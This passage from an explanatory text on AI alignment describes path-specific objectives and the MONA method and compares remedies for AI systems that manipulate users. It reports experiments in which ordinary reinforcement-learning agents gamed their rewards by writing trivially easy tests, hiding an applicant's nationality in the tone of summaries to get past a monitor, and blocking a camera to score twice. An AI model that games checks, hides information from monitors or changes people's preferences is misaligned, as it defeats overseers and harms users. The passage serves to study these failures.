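Path-specific objectives, which ignore any reward gained through influence, leave the horizon alone. Farquhar and colleagues start with a causal diagram of the agent's action, its reward U and a delicate variable Z, such as a user's preferences. They choose a baseline action, ā, and work out in simulation how Z would develop if the agent took it. They then score every candidate action a as though Z had developed in that way:

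E[U(a, Z(ā))] − E[U(ā, Z(ā))].

An ordinary agent would use Z(a), the preferences that its own action produces, so it would benefit from producing preferences that are easy to satisfy. This agent instead uses Z(ā), which is the same whatever it does. The second term is also the same for every action, so it does not affect which action the agent chooses.

Suppose that without the service, Omar's taste for rants would have risen from 2 to 4. The service would then count every rant as 4, even after making him love them. Changing him and showing nine rants would score 36, while ten documentaries would still score 60. Like counterfactual reward learning, the method depends on what would have happened under a default, but it applies to the person as well as to the learned goal.

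The method removes the agent's reason to change Omar, but gives it no reason to avoid changing him. If two documentaries are both worth 6 to him and one also leaves him furious with his neighbours, the service will treat them as equal. The method therefore assumes that accidental changes do less harm than changes an agent would seek. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in many real settings, and point out that it failed in Farquhar and colleagues' own recommender simulation.

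This may still be better than rewarding a system for keeping people as they are. Krueger and colleagues point out that such a reward could also prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

### Replacing planning with approval

A short-sighted system is less capable because it cannot learn a plan that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to restore some of that ability by having an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. An ordinary agent chooses its action to maximise

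reward now + expected later rewards,

while a MONA agent maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The overseer bases approval on how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, before seeing the results. The agent can therefore learn to take a first step towards a distant goal, but only if the overseer can see how that step would help.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams like those of Everitt and Hutter to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate its current action.

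The researchers tested MONA on three tasks, two of them with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In the programming task, the model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and then for code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better, although both methods used the same rewards.

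In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to pass the information on through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the finances of an English teacher more doubtfully than those of a Welsh teacher with identical figures. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and the same change did not affect it.

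The penalty for mentioning nationality seems to have had little to do with the model hiding that information in its tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information this way. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training over several steps can produce hidden signals than that monitoring causes them.

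In the third task, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score twice. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but at some horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

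### When approval depends on results

In a further experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used its score as the approval, in place of the overseer's judgement. The model soon went back to encoding nationality in its summaries, because the copy used these hints to make better decisions. They conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

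The same problem would arise with Omar. If an overseer based approval of each step on the total satisfaction that would follow, the step that changes him would get 81. Showing a documentary would earn 6 now and 54 in approval, a total of 60, so the service would change him, as it would if it planned all ten steps itself. An overseer who thought it wrong to change him could withhold approval, and the service would then not be rewarded for learning the plan.

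This conflicts with a common remedy for proxy error, giving evaluators more information about results. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing people simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. That would expose the "any song in a week" lesson, but rating consequences also rewards a system for arranging ones that people will like, including by changing the people. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval independent of results and reduce sycophancy in other ways.

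The MONA paper acknowledges that the method does not prevent sycophancy, since a flattering answer earns its reward in one step. MONA also rules out good plans that an overseer cannot follow. The paper's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this drawback, the paper advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. The experiments involved tests, summaries and a camera rather than people whose preferences could change. They support the idea that removing later rewards removes multi-step cheating, but they do not show that MONA would protect someone like Omar.

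### Comparing the remedies

An overseer who approves actions in advance must still decide which changes in a person are welcome. People who think there is no fixed target will say that no training method can decide this. They recommend limiting the system's influence or requiring the agreement of every self the person might become, as unambiguous desirability does, and accepting that the system will often do nothing. The table lists the remedies above along with others from earlier sections.

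| Remedy | Cause it assumes | What it leaves untouched | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about values | Errors in the proxy | A badly defined target, and changes in what people want | A mathematical case for deferring to people, if the right goal is among those considered |
| Filtering and safety data | Errors in the feedback | Borderline cases and new tactics | Mixed results with simulated chatbot users |
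| Quantilisation | Too hard a search | Manipulation that is common among ordinary actions | A mathematical bound on expected harm |
| Reference-model penalties | Too hard a search | Manipulation that the reference model already practises | A guarantee for the chi-squared version, and good results in benchmark environments |
| Shorter planning horizon | Influence that pays off later | Clickbait, flattery and side effects | Less drift in a simulated recommender |
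| Longer planning horizon | Ignoring the later costs of influence | Influence that stays profitable | YouTube's test against clickbait |
| Context swapping | Selection that rewards earlier influence | Influence in more realistic settings | Success in simple tests, but not in a simulated recommender |
| Counterfactual reward learning | Control over the learning process | A badly chosen default, and side effects on people | Experiments on a small grid |
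| Path-specific objectives | Reward gained through influence | Side effects | Slower drift in a simulated recommender |
| MONA | Plans over several steps that an overseer does not understand | Deception in one step, and the overseer's own mistakes | Three experiments, none of which involved people's preferences |
| Preference-shift penalties | Influence on preferences | The choice of baseline, and the loss of welcome influence | A simulated recommender, at a cost of about 30% in engagement |
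| Unambiguous desirability | The lack of a fixed target | Cases where a person's possible selves disagree, in which it may allow only inaction | Constructed examples |
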